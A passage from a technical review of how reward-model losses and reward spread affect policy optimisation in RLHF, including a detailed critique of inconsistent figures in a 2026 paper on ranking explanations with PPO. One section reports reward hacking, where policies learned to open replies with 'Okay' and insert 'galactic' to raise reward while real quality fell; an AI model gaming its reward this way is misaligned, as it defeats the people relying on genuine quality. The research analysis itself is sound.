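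To test this, they used a large reward model to estimate the probability that one answer beats another, then used these probabilities to generate labels with different numbers of levels. The table gives the accuracy of the trained reward models on RewardBench, a public test set, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
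| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. On held-out pairs from the training data set, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. The simulated labels also had the correct average by design, but people may use "slightly better" differently, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

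A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced some of them with ties. With 25% ties, Gemma's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 93.6% to 94.7%, and its cross-entropy against the estimated probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60. Giving every answer the same score would give a cross-entropy of 0.69. A value of 6.48 is possible only if the average gap between the two answers' scores is at least 5.8, so the model trained without ties ordered most pairs correctly but made the gaps far too wide. Training only on ties reduced accuracy to 48%, about the same as random guessing.

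### Choosing a loss for noisy labels

Developers should find out what kind of noise their annotations contain before they choose a loss. If raters use different scales, one rater should judge all the answers to a prompt, and the loss should depend only on differences within that prompt. This provably removes constant offsets between raters, and a loss that uses only the order of the answers also removes differences in how widely they spread their scores.

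If the errors are random, developers should keep ties and degrees of preference and collect several labels per answer or pair where they can. A proof and measurements both support the benefit of graded labels, but the proof assumes that the labels average to the correct value, and the measurements used simulated judges. It is a conjecture that human labels will bring the same gain.

When more than about 10% of comparisons are wrong, a classifier trained on wins and losses is worth testing against Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues measured its advantage in best-of-500 selection, and its advantage in PPO is a conjecture. Choosing a pairwise loss over a listwise one because labels are noisy also rests on conjecture, and the LambdaMART results are evidence against it. With a listwise loss, raising the temperature is a reasonable first response to unreliable top labels because it reduces the weight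 of each mistake, but the best temperature has to be chosen using validation data.

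## How the spread of rewards affects policy optimisation

A reward model's training loss affects the policy only through the scores, which the optimiser transforms before updating the policy. It subtracts a baseline, may divide by a standard deviation, and uses the result to weight a gradient. These steps remove some effects of the choice of loss and amplify others.

### From score to update

Leaving aside PPO's clipping, policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO move the policy's parameters in the direction

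$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, and the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that raises an answer's probability fastest.

Suppose the five guitar explanations are the only answers a policy can give. Each has its own adjustable parameter, a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The average push on the logit of explanation $i$ is then

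$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If all five are equally likely, the ListNet scores push the best explanation by 0.078 and the nonsense by −0.078. The regression scores push them by only 0.0024 and −0.0036.

For a group of $m$ sampled answers, we can also write the update as a sum over pairs, with $g_i$ for the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability:

$$\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

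*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards for coding agents, uses this kind of identity to show that if two scores are in the right order, an error in the gap between them can rescale the pair's contribution to the update but can't reverse it. Compression that preserves the order therefore never trains the policy to prefer the worse of two answers. But if it shrinks some gaps more than others, the pairs with the widest remaining gaps dominate the update.

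### Small gradients, the KL penalty and a noisy baseline

Narrow rewards give small gradients. With plain gradient steps, the regression scores would move the policy roughly 24 times more slowly than the ListNet scores. A higher learning rate could compensate, and Adam largely does so automatically. Small gradients are therefore a problem mainly when another part of the update does not shrink with them.

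The KL penalty is one example. Dividing every reward by ten gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{r}{10}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{10}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-10\,\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

so the best policy is the same as with the original rewards and a penalty ten times as heavy. Suppose again that all five explanations start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy that fully optimises the ListNet scores raises its average label from 0.53 to 0.89. With the regression scores, the optimum is only 0.56, so more training would not help. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.004 would raise it to 0.80, and most of the remaining shortfall comes from the tie between the best two explanations.

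Standardising the rewards can also stop the penalty from dominating narrow rewards, provided the penalty is kept as a separate term. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes GRPO's objective this way, so standardising enlarges narrow rewards without enlarging the penalty. If developers instead subtract the penalty from each reward before standardising, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges both, and the penalty still dominates.

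PPO's value function also introduces errors. Suppose its prediction for the guitar prompt is 0.05 too high. With the regression scores, even the best explanation then has an advantage of −0.04, so PPO lowers the probability of any explanation it samples. With the ListNet scores, the best explanation still has an advantage of 0.34.

The baseline error cancels over many samples, because the policy can't make all its answers less probable at once. With an exact baseline, it takes about three samples for the average push on the best explanation to match its random error, whichever scores the policy trains on. With the baseline 0.05 too high, it takes about 47 samples with the regression scores and about two with the ListNet scores.

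Bailleux and colleagues give a similar reason for PPO's failure with regression rewards: noise dominates the advantages when the scores are too close together. This is plausible if the value function's errors do not shrink with the rewards it learns to predict.

### What standardising repairs

The table gives the scores of the five explanations after GRPO has standardised them. It also gives the standardised scores if we first add errors of −0.02, 0, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01 to both sets of scores. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

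| Explanation | Regression | Regression with errors | ListNet | ListNet with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the evidence | 1.03 | −0.39 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Short reason | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Bare assertion | 0.17 | 1.57 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Wrong relation | −0.69 | −1.37 | −0.72 | −0.80 |
| Nonsense | −1.54 | −0.39 | −1.41 | −1.40 |

Without errors, the two sets of advantages are similar. Errors hardly change the ListNet advantages, but under regression they give the best explanation and the nonsense equally negative advantages and the bare assertion a large positive one.

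If we instead drew these errors at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the nonsense would outscore the best explanation 14% of the time with regression and almost never with ListNet. On average, the errors would make up about 70% of the variance within the group for regression and 0.4% for ListNet. Errors like these are one reason some methods use ranks instead of scores.

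The comparison assumes that both reward models make errors of the same size. Even if regression shrinks the errors along with the gaps between scores, rounding errors remain. Many language models run in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has steps of about 0.004 just above 0.5. Rounding to those steps distorts the gaps between regression scores far more than the gaps between ListNet scores.

Larger batches average out errors that are independent across answers, but not a mistake that the reward model repeats on every answer of a certain kind.

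### The free level of each prompt

The Bradley-Terry and ListNet losses don't determine each prompt's average score, but regression does. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that, with the Bradley-Terry loss, differences between these averages can therefore account for any share of the score variance, from none to almost all.

GRPO removes each prompt's overall reward level when it subtracts the group's mean, but PPO's value function has to learn it. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes PPO's policy gradient but not the gradient of methods that use only reward differences. Suppose a reward model's scores are all about 3 too high for one prompt and 3 too low for another, and the value function still predicts 0 for both. PPO then makes nearly every sampled answer to the first prompt more probable and nearly every sampled answer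 to the second less probable, whatever their quality.

The problem is worst early in training, before the value function has learned the levels. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also argues that, for long answers, the value function's early predictions hardly vary with the rewards, so almost all the variance of the rewards passes into the advantages. According to the paper, this makes PPO more sensitive to its clipping and KL limits. A wide spread of rewards can therefore make PPO less stable, especially if much of the spread is between prompts.

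Leaving each prompt's average score unconstrained also interferes with rescaling. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 3, the total variance is 10. Dividing all the scores by their overall standard deviation then reduces the variance within prompts from 1 to 0.1.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy learns slowly if the reward model hardly separates the answers it tends to write. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the policy's average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

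$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average is over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score.

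Learning can be fast even when the initial gradient is small, because the gradient can grow. The proof rules out rapid growth by showing that the objective's higher derivatives are also small.

If the guitar explanations were typical of all prompts, the regression scores would have about 560 times less variance than the ListNet scores, and the minimum time would be about eight times as long. The actual slowdown could be greater. With no KL penalty, dividing all rewards by 24 makes plain gradient training exactly 24 times slower.

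The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It leaves out sampling noise, the Adam optimiser and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it can't show on its own that narrow rewards slow down GRPO. It also gives only a minimum for the time learning takes, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

A reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order, does not determine its reward variance. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model. They also prove that training can be fast with a model that gets almost every pair wrong, as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest. But if a developer samples several answers and picks the one the reward model scores highest, a perfectly accurate model is always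 optimal.

### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with seven different rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the "true" reward. Five of the seven rewards came from models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM. These five differed in the share of prompts for which the pairs came from the policy itself instead of an existing data set, UltraFeedback. The sixth was the true reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the order of the answers to each prompt. The seventh was the true reward unchanged.

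The policy was trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which uses the average reward of the other sampled answers as the baseline but does not divide by a standard deviation. The policy generated two answers per prompt, and the KL coefficient was 0.05.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
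| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first rescaled each reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, about three quarters of the variance came from differences between prompts, which could not help the policy choose an answer. The five trained models may have higher reward variance partly because a small training penalty kept their scores centred near zero, which limits differences between prompts.

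The policy improved much more slowly with the shrunken reward than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could even raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. With the accurate rewards, the policy also drifted less from its starting point to reach the same true reward.

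The result for the shrunken reward shows that accuracy is not enough, but it does not test uniform compression like that in the guitar example, because the researchers' rescaling would have removed uniform compression before policy training began. Half the prompts gave the policy almost no signal, and a single multiplier for all prompts could not restore it. GRPO would have restored most of it by standardising the rewards for each prompt separately.

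Razin and colleagues also calculated correlations across the six reward models, leaving out the true reward. They repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, changing one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the gain in reward after one epoch. For the last column, they averaged each model's variance with its accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Variance with accuracy and gain in true reward |
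|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, starting policy tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another rescaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Reward variance predicted well how fast the policy raised the reward it trained on. It predicted gains in the true reward well only for the larger policy, though six reward models are too few for precise correlations. Combining variance with accuracy gave a better prediction in every experiment.

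The theorem doesn't easily explain the last row. In this experiment the researchers divided each model's scores by their typical spread within prompts, so all six models started policy training with the same average reward variance. The bound is therefore the same for all of them, up to the constant $C$. Yet their variances under the earlier rescaling still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in training reward. Something else correlated with high variance must have mattered, perhaps how evenly the signal was spread over prompts or how easily the policy could learn from it.

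In preliminary experiments, multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the trends either. Razin and colleagues suggest that noise may dominate the sampled gradients when reward variance is low, which a multiplier can't fix.

### Wide scores that are wrong

A wide gap between rewards speeds up learning even when it favours the worse answer. Suppose a reward model scores a bad answer 0.1 above a good one, and the starting policy writes both equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy writes the bad answer 2.7 times as often as the good one. With a gap of 1, the optimal policy writes the bad answer 22,000 times as often.

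Razin and colleagues found a milder case when they compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy in their main comparison and in a repeat with larger policies. Training Pythia-2.8B with RM-Gemma-2B increased that reward model's score by 0.58, the most of the four, but the true reward by only 0.09, the least. Training it with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B increased that model's score by 0.29 and the true reward by 0.17. RM-Gemma-2B ranked 64% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, compared with 74% for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

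No reward model was best for every policy. Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. Developers should therefore measure a reward model's accuracy and reward variance on answers from the policy they plan to train.

With longer training, quality can fall while the reward continues to rise. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing on Bradley-Terry rewards. They subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Over 200 steps, the score on an outside counselling benchmark rose to 3.69 then fell to 3.37, and the creative-writing score rose to 58.9 then fell to 54.8.

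The policies had learned to produce features that the reward models scored highly. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". When a second language model looked for such features during training and wrote penalties for them, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5. Baldo and colleagues did not vary the spread of the scores, so although their results show that wrong scores are dangerous, they do not show how much wider gaps between scores add to that danger.

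Compression can even help by limiting the damage from a bad answer with a very high score. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses the probability that an answer beats a reference answer as the reward. If that probability is a logistic function of the score difference, increasing the difference from 3 to 6 raises the reward only from 0.95 to 0.998. The paper argues that the smaller advantages in this range make training less likely to push the policy towards extreme scores. Compression does not limit the damage from a bad answer that wrongly scores just above the reference.

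### Later work on reward variance

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that the expected improvement from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. This result runs in the opposite direction to the theorem of Razin and colleagues, and the paper extends the analysis to GRPO. It uses the result to choose training prompts, which is often easier than changing the reward model, since a prompt whose answers all get nearly the same score provides little training signal, whatever the reason for the similar scores.

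Yang and colleagues change the rewards directly. For each group of answers, their method finds the rewards with the greatest variance that keep the same average, stay within fixed limits and do not reverse the order of any two answers. These rewards take at most three different values. With limits of 0 and 1 and equally likely answers, the ListNet scores for the guitar explanations become 1, 1, 0.59, 0 and 0, and the regression scores become 1, 1, 0.49, 0 and 0. The method therefore removes the gap of 0.20 between the ListNet scores of the best two explanations.

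Yang and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a method that first adjusts the rewards, training Pythia policies four times with each of two reward models. Their method gave higher true rewards after the same number of steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation after the adjustment, so the advantages have the same variance with or without it. The gain therefore probably comes from the changed shape of the reward distribution, and it is weak evidence that more variance speeds up GRPO.

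Low variance can also have a harmless cause. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored answers on several criteria and found that the weighted average of all the criteria had a lower variance within prompts (0.10) than accuracy alone (0.17). The paper treats the lower variance as a weaker learning signal. However, averages usually vary less than their parts, partly because errors cancel, so the averaged score could also be more accurate.

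*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which answers have the wrong scores. The push on an answer's logit is its advantage times its probability, so a common mediocre answer can get a larger push than a rare excellent one. Suppose a policy writes the best guitar explanation 2% of the time, the bare assertion 40% and the nonsense 58%. If the rewards equal the labels, the push is 0.012 on the best explanation and 0.099 on the bare assertion. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall around mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

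Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the bare assertion a score of 0.14, the same as the nonsense. The push on the best explanation rises to 0.015, while the push on the bare assertion becomes slightly negative. The error helps the policy move towards the best explanation even though it lowers the reward variance from 0.053 to 0.012. Higher variance is therefore not always better, even when the extra variance comes from correct scores.

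An answer's exact score usually matters little if it is below the policy's average, because the answer is unlikely to gain probability anyway. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also matter little. These results are for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by how much harm they are expected to do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy, but the correlations were sometimes still weak.

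Research has found that giving partial credit can slow learning if the starting policy writes partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. Reward models trained on graded labels carry this risk even if they reproduce every grade exactly.

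## The 2026 experiment on ranking explanations with PPO

Razin and colleagues varied the data behind their reward models but kept the Bradley-Terry loss. Bailleux and colleagues varied the loss and then trained policies with PPO on the resulting rewards. Their paper appeared in April 2026 and came out that July in the Findings volume of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. It reports a large advantage for ListNet over regression, but many of its figures conflict. The regression rewards also ordered the explanations less accurately and spanned a narrower range, so we can't tell from the PPO results which difference mattered.

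### Building the explanations and their labels

The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For each premise and hypothesis, the researchers assembled five explanations of the correct answer, one per quality tier. The top-tier explanation comes from e-SNLI, a data set of explanations written by people, and the other four come from templates. The researchers then drew each explanation's label at random from the range for its tier.

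| Tier | Label range | Explanation when the premise implies the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.70–1.00 | Written by a person |
| Good | 0.50–0.85 | States that the two "convey compatible information" |
| Fair | 0.30–0.70 | "The premise supports the hypothesis." |
| Poor | 0.10–0.50 | Calls the pair a contradiction |
| Nonsense | 0.00–0.30 | Penguin migration and umbrellas |

The rule then adds 0.05 if the explanation names the correct relation, 0.03 if it uses words such as "because" and 0.02 if it reuses enough words from the premise and hypothesis. It subtracts 0.10 from gold and good explanations with fewer than 15 words, and 0.30 from gibberish outside the nonsense tier.

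The label ranges of neighbouring tiers overlap, so an explanation from a better tier sometimes gets a lower label than one from a worse tier. This overlap alone would put at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order for 49% of items. The paper reports 54% for SNLI, 56% for MultiNLI and 78% for Delta-NLI, three inference data sets it converted in this way. The penalty for short explanations may explain some of the difference, since both good-tier templates printed in the paper have ten words or fewer.

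Nothing in the explanation accounts for the random draw, whereas two people may disagree about an explanation because they notice different things in it. The researchers set the order of the tiers when they designed the experiment and did not ask people to check it.

The templates also make the task easy. A reward model can recognise most of the lower-tier explanations from a few fixed words, without judging whether they are correct. It is uncertain whether humans wrote the top-tier explanations, because the paper also prints templates for gold explanations. The template for implication contains the quoted premise and hypothesis and a claim that the premise has enough information to conclude the hypothesis. The guitar explanation labelled 0.92 begins with this template and then adds a reason. A policy that learned to copy the template might earn a high reward for any implication pair without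 giving a reason.

### The reward models and the PPO runs

Three of the seven reward models were encoders, which are language models that process text but do not generate it (BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3, with 110 to 184 million parameters). The other four were text-generating models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters (Phi-2, Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Mistral-7B), stored at 4-bit precision to save memory. Each had a small two-layer network on top that produced the score. The paper reports using the same training settings in all experiments, so regression did not get its own learning rate.

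The policy was GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters. PPO used batches of 128, a KL coefficient of 0.1 and, according to the appendix, 3,000 steps. The table combines the main results for the reward models and the policies. The paper gives two sets of values for ListNet and reports no quality marks or error rates for the policies trained on RankNet and ApproxNDCG rewards.

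| Loss | Spearman | Separation ratio | PPO steps to converge | Quality out of 5 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.512 | 0.089 | did not converge | 2.9 | 34% |
| Binary (Bradley-Terry) | 0.547 | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| RankNet | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 | – | – |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 | – | – |
| ListNet | 0.798 or 0.920 | 0.847 or 0.920 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

Bailleux and colleagues also compared PPO with two methods that do not train a policy on rewards. Generating one explanation directly gave a quality of 3.1 with 28% errors. Generating several and choosing the best with a ranking model gave 3.8 with 15% errors. This second method achieved most of the gain in quality without PPO, using only the order of the ranking model's scores.

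The paper doesn't report who gave the quality marks, how many explanations they marked or what counted as an error. The appendix "Human Validation" compares the reward models' orderings with the order of the tiers and states that the researchers did not run a new annotator study. The marks could come from people or from a language model. If they came from one of the reward models, they would mainly measure how well PPO raised its own reward.

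The paper doesn't define convergence either, and it reports no reward curves or repeated PPO runs. If a policy failed to converge, its reward could have stayed flat, risen and then collapsed, or still been rising when training stopped. Only the collapse would be instability in the usual sense. The paper also gives no marks for GPT-2 medium before PPO, so we can't tell whether regression rewards made it worse or left it unchanged.

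The 3,200 steps for the binary loss exceed the 3,000 in the stated set-up, so either at least one run must have lasted longer or the paper counts steps in two ways. The running times are also hard to reconcile, because a PPO step should take the same time with either reward model. Subtracting the reward model's training time from the total leaves 1.1 hours of PPO for the binary loss and 0.7 hours for ListNet, or about 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per step.

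### Which reward model the main results describe

The main comparison of losses is supposed to use RoBERTa, but its figures for regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG match those in an appendix table for DeBERTa to three decimal places on all three measures the tables share. Only ListNet differs, with an NDCG of 0.996 in the main table and 0.912 in the appendix. Two different networks are unlikely to match so exactly on nine figures, so the main table probably compares ListNet on RoBERTa with the other losses on DeBERTa.

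RoBERTa's own results with ListNet also conflict:

| Measure | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.996 | 0.891 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.920 | 0.751 |
| Separation ratio | 0.920 | 0.765 |

The main text and the appendix give the same NDCG and Spearman figures for BERT and DeBERTa, but different ones for RoBERTa. RoBERTa is the best encoder on the main text's figures and second to DeBERTa on the appendix's. The comparison of losses within DeBERTa is more coherent, and ListNet still does best there, with a separation ratio of 0.847.

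It is unclear which of these models supplied the PPO rewards. One table names DeBERTa, the table of quality marks lists RoBERTa's ratio of 0.920, and the technical appendix describes a reward model built on BERT.

### Claims about data sets and model size

According to the abstract, listwise losses suit well-separated tiers, while pairwise losses work better with noisy natural annotations. The table gives the Spearman correlations for all four data sets in the comparison. WinoWhy contains explanations of commonsense judgements.

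| Data set | Regression | RankNet | ApproxNDCG | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.523 | 0.689 | 0.728 | 0.812 |
| Delta-NLI | 0.512 | 0.674 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| WinoWhy | 0.478 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.768 |
| MultiNLI | 0.456 | 0.612 | 0.651 | 0.741 |

ListNet leads on all four by similar margins, and RankNet never beats even ApproxNDCG. The same order holds for NDCG and the other ranking measures. One experiment compares overlapping and non-overlapping label ranges, but it doesn't compare the losses under the two conditions. The paper's results therefore don't support the claim about pairwise losses.

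The abstract also says that ranking losses separate scores better than regression in every domain tested. But the results for individual data sets include only measures of order. Several other tables give separation ratios for each loss without identifying the data set, so they can't show that the advantage holds in every domain. LambdaRank appears in the abstract and the methods but has no results.

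Some of the sample sizes don't match. According to the construction appendix, the researchers graded 700 Delta-NLI examples, but the results come from 1,785 validation queries. The researchers also report that MultiNLI, with 700 varied examples, outperforms the much larger SNLI by 11% in NDCG, and they conclude that diversity matters more than size. But in the results by data set, ListNet's NDCG is lower on MultiNLI (0.889) than on e-SNLI (0.924), which adds explanations to SNLI. MultiNLI leads SNLI by only 0.3% in the statistics for the graded data sets.

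The paper also reports that small encoders can match much larger models. All four larger models have perfect scores for NDCG, mean average precision and Spearman correlation, and RoBERTa comes close if its NDCG is 0.996 rather than 0.891. But a model that recognised every tier perfectly would have an average Spearman correlation of only about 0.95 with labels drawn from overlapping ranges, because it couldn't predict which neighbouring labels were reversed. A perfect score is possible if the test used ranges that don't overlap, though the paper itself calls such data too easy and its perfect metrics unusable. It is also possible if the seed for the random draw depended only on the explanation's text, because a template would then get the same label every time and a model could memorise it.

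The paper also lacks evidence of transfer to other tasks. The main text refers readers to an appendix for results on three commonsense benchmarks and further PPO results, but the appendix contains neither.

### Comparing the scores with what the losses should produce

The calculations in this part are not from the paper. They use the tier ranges without the small adjustments, and they assume a model that recognises the tier of every explanation but can't predict the random draw.

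| Loss | Expected separation ratio | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.93 | 0.089 |
| ListNet, $\tau=1$ | about 0.93 | 0.847 or 0.920 |
| RankNet | about 10 or more | 0.341 |

ListNet's result is close to what its minimiser predicts, and regression should have nearly the same ratio.

RankNet should have by far the widest scores. A gold explanation gets a higher label than a good one in 89% of items, so the best gap between their scores is

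$$\log\frac{0.893}{0.107}\approx 2.1$$

The average labels of these two tiers are only 0.175 apart. The best gaps between the remaining neighbouring tiers are 1.8, 1.9 and 1.6, so the top and bottom tiers should be at least 7.5 apart, but the paper reports a range of 0.43 for all of RankNet's scores.

RankNet's final training loss was 0.110, which is too low for undertraining to explain its narrow scores. With a score range of 0.43, the loss for a single pair can't be lower than 0.50. An average loss of 0.110 requires an average gap of more than 2, and the printed formula, which sums the pairs instead of averaging them, would require even wider gaps. The researchers may have rescaled the scores before measuring their spread, but the paper doesn't mention this and says that the reward model outputs raw scores. If RankNet's raw scores were the widest, its slower PPO training would contradict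 the claim that wider scores make PPO converge faster.

The binary loss has the same formula as RankNet, so the difference between their ratios of 0.124 and 0.341 needs another explanation. The paper says that computation grows linearly with the number of explanations for the binary loss and quadratically for RankNet. This suggests that the binary version used fewer pairs, but the paper doesn't say which ones. If it used only a few easy pairs, such as gold against nonsense, the reward model would have learned little about the middle tiers. The binary results would then reflect the choice of pairs, not a failure of binary preferences.

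The ratios also depend on a label spread that the tier ranges can't produce. The paper divides the spread of its scores by a label standard deviation of 0.481, but the ranges give 0.27. Labels between 0 and 1 reach the maximum of 0.5 only if half are 0 and half are 1. According to the paper's own statistics, the labels for one item span about 0.71, which limits their standard deviation to 0.35. If the reported score spreads are right and the label spread is 0.27, the separation ratios become:

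| Loss | Standard deviation of scores | Reported ratio | Ratio with a label spread of 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.16 |
| RankNet | 0.164 | 0.341 | 0.60 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.93 |
| ListNet | 0.407 | 0.847 | 1.50 |

ListNet would then exaggerate the differences between explanations by half, and the spread of ApproxNDCG's scores would be closest to that of the labels. Regression's scores would still have the narrowest spread.

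### Training losses and NDCG

With five labels between 0 and 1, the printed ListNet formula can't give a loss below 1.49, the lowest possible entropy of the target shares. The reported training loss is 0.428 after one pass over the data and 0.132 after 50, so the code must differ from the formula. For the guitar explanations, dividing labels and scores by a temperature of 0.1 and then averaging over the five terms would lower the minimum loss from 1.57 to 0.10, which could explain the reported losses. Readers who reimplement the formula as printed may get a different result.

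The regression loss is also too low, unless the code halves it. With a label standard deviation of 0.27 and a separation ratio of 0.089, the mean squared error must be at least 0.061, even if scores and labels are perfectly correlated. The reported training loss is 0.034. Some programs halve the squared error to simplify its derivative, and for a correlation of 0.5 half the error comes to exactly 0.034. This would support a label spread of 0.27 instead of 0.481. It would also mean that, after 50 passes, regression still had 92% of the squared error it would get from always predicting the average label. (The ratio comes from validation data, so the other possibility is that scores were much more spread out on the training data.)

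The NDCG values are harder to explain because they don't match the Spearman correlations. For labels in these ranges, random orderings have an average NDCG of 0.83. Regression's 0.789 and the binary loss's 0.815 would therefore be worse than random, yet their Spearman correlations of 0.51 and 0.55 are much better than random. Calculating NDCG from grades of 4 to 0 would lower the random average to 0.72, below both values. But regression's results after its first pass, an NDCG of 0.612 and a Spearman correlation of 0.298, would still be inconsistent for lists of five.

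The agreement rates have a similar problem. On 200 e-SNLI items, ListNet put 87% of pairs in the right order, RankNet 76% and regression 62%. But regression's Kendall correlation on the full e-SNLI validation set is 0.412. Kendall correlation is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones, so this corresponds to 71% of pairs in the right order rather than 62%. The paper also compares ListNet's 87% with the 87% agreement among e-SNLI's annotators, but the match means little because those annotators did not rank template-generated explanations.

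### Why regression may have failed

Both versions of the regression figures suggest that the model hardly learned the task. After dozens of passes over the data, it failed to separate a handful of templates, including one about penguins and umbrellas that should have been easy to distinguish. Squared error favours well-separated scores on these labels, so the loss is a less likely cause than an unsuitable learning rate, too much regularisation or a fault in the code. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, MSE did almost as well as ListNet.

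The KL penalty is the most direct explanation for the PPO results. The paper gives the range of the regression scores as 0.04 in one table and 0.094 in another. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, even the larger range lets the optimal policy multiply the odds of the best explanation against the worst by only 2.6. The binary loss has a range of 0.16, which gives a factor of 5, and ListNet has a range of 0.889, which gives about 7,000. A policy trained on regression rewards should therefore stay close to its starting point, which fits the reported quality scores of 2.9 for regression, 3.2 for the binary loss and 4.1 for ListNet.

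Another possibility is that the regression run was too short. In the paper's results, the number of PPO steps to convergence falls smoothly as the separation ratio rises, roughly in proportion to the ratio to the power of −0.6. Extending this trend to a ratio of 0.089 gives about 4,000 steps, so if the run stopped at 3,000, it may have ended before PPO could converge. Four data points are weak evidence for such a trend, but the paper doesn't explain why a ratio of 0.124 should be enough for PPO and 0.089 should not.

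Bailleux and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to score compression, but the poor order of the regression scores could also explain it. In the paper's results, every loss with a higher separation ratio also has a higher Spearman correlation, so the same results would appear if only the order mattered. A reward model that ranks about a third of pairs wrongly gives the policy a misleading training signal, and multiplying its scores by a constant would not correct that.

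All these measurements come from the five prepared explanations for each item. During PPO, the reward model scores text that GPT-2 medium writes, which may not resemble any of the templates. A ListNet model could give nearly all fluent text a score of about 0.9, so its reward variance on the policy's answers would be low even with a separation ratio near 1. The paper doesn't report the spread or accuracy of any reward model's scores on the policy's explanations.

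### Code and control runs

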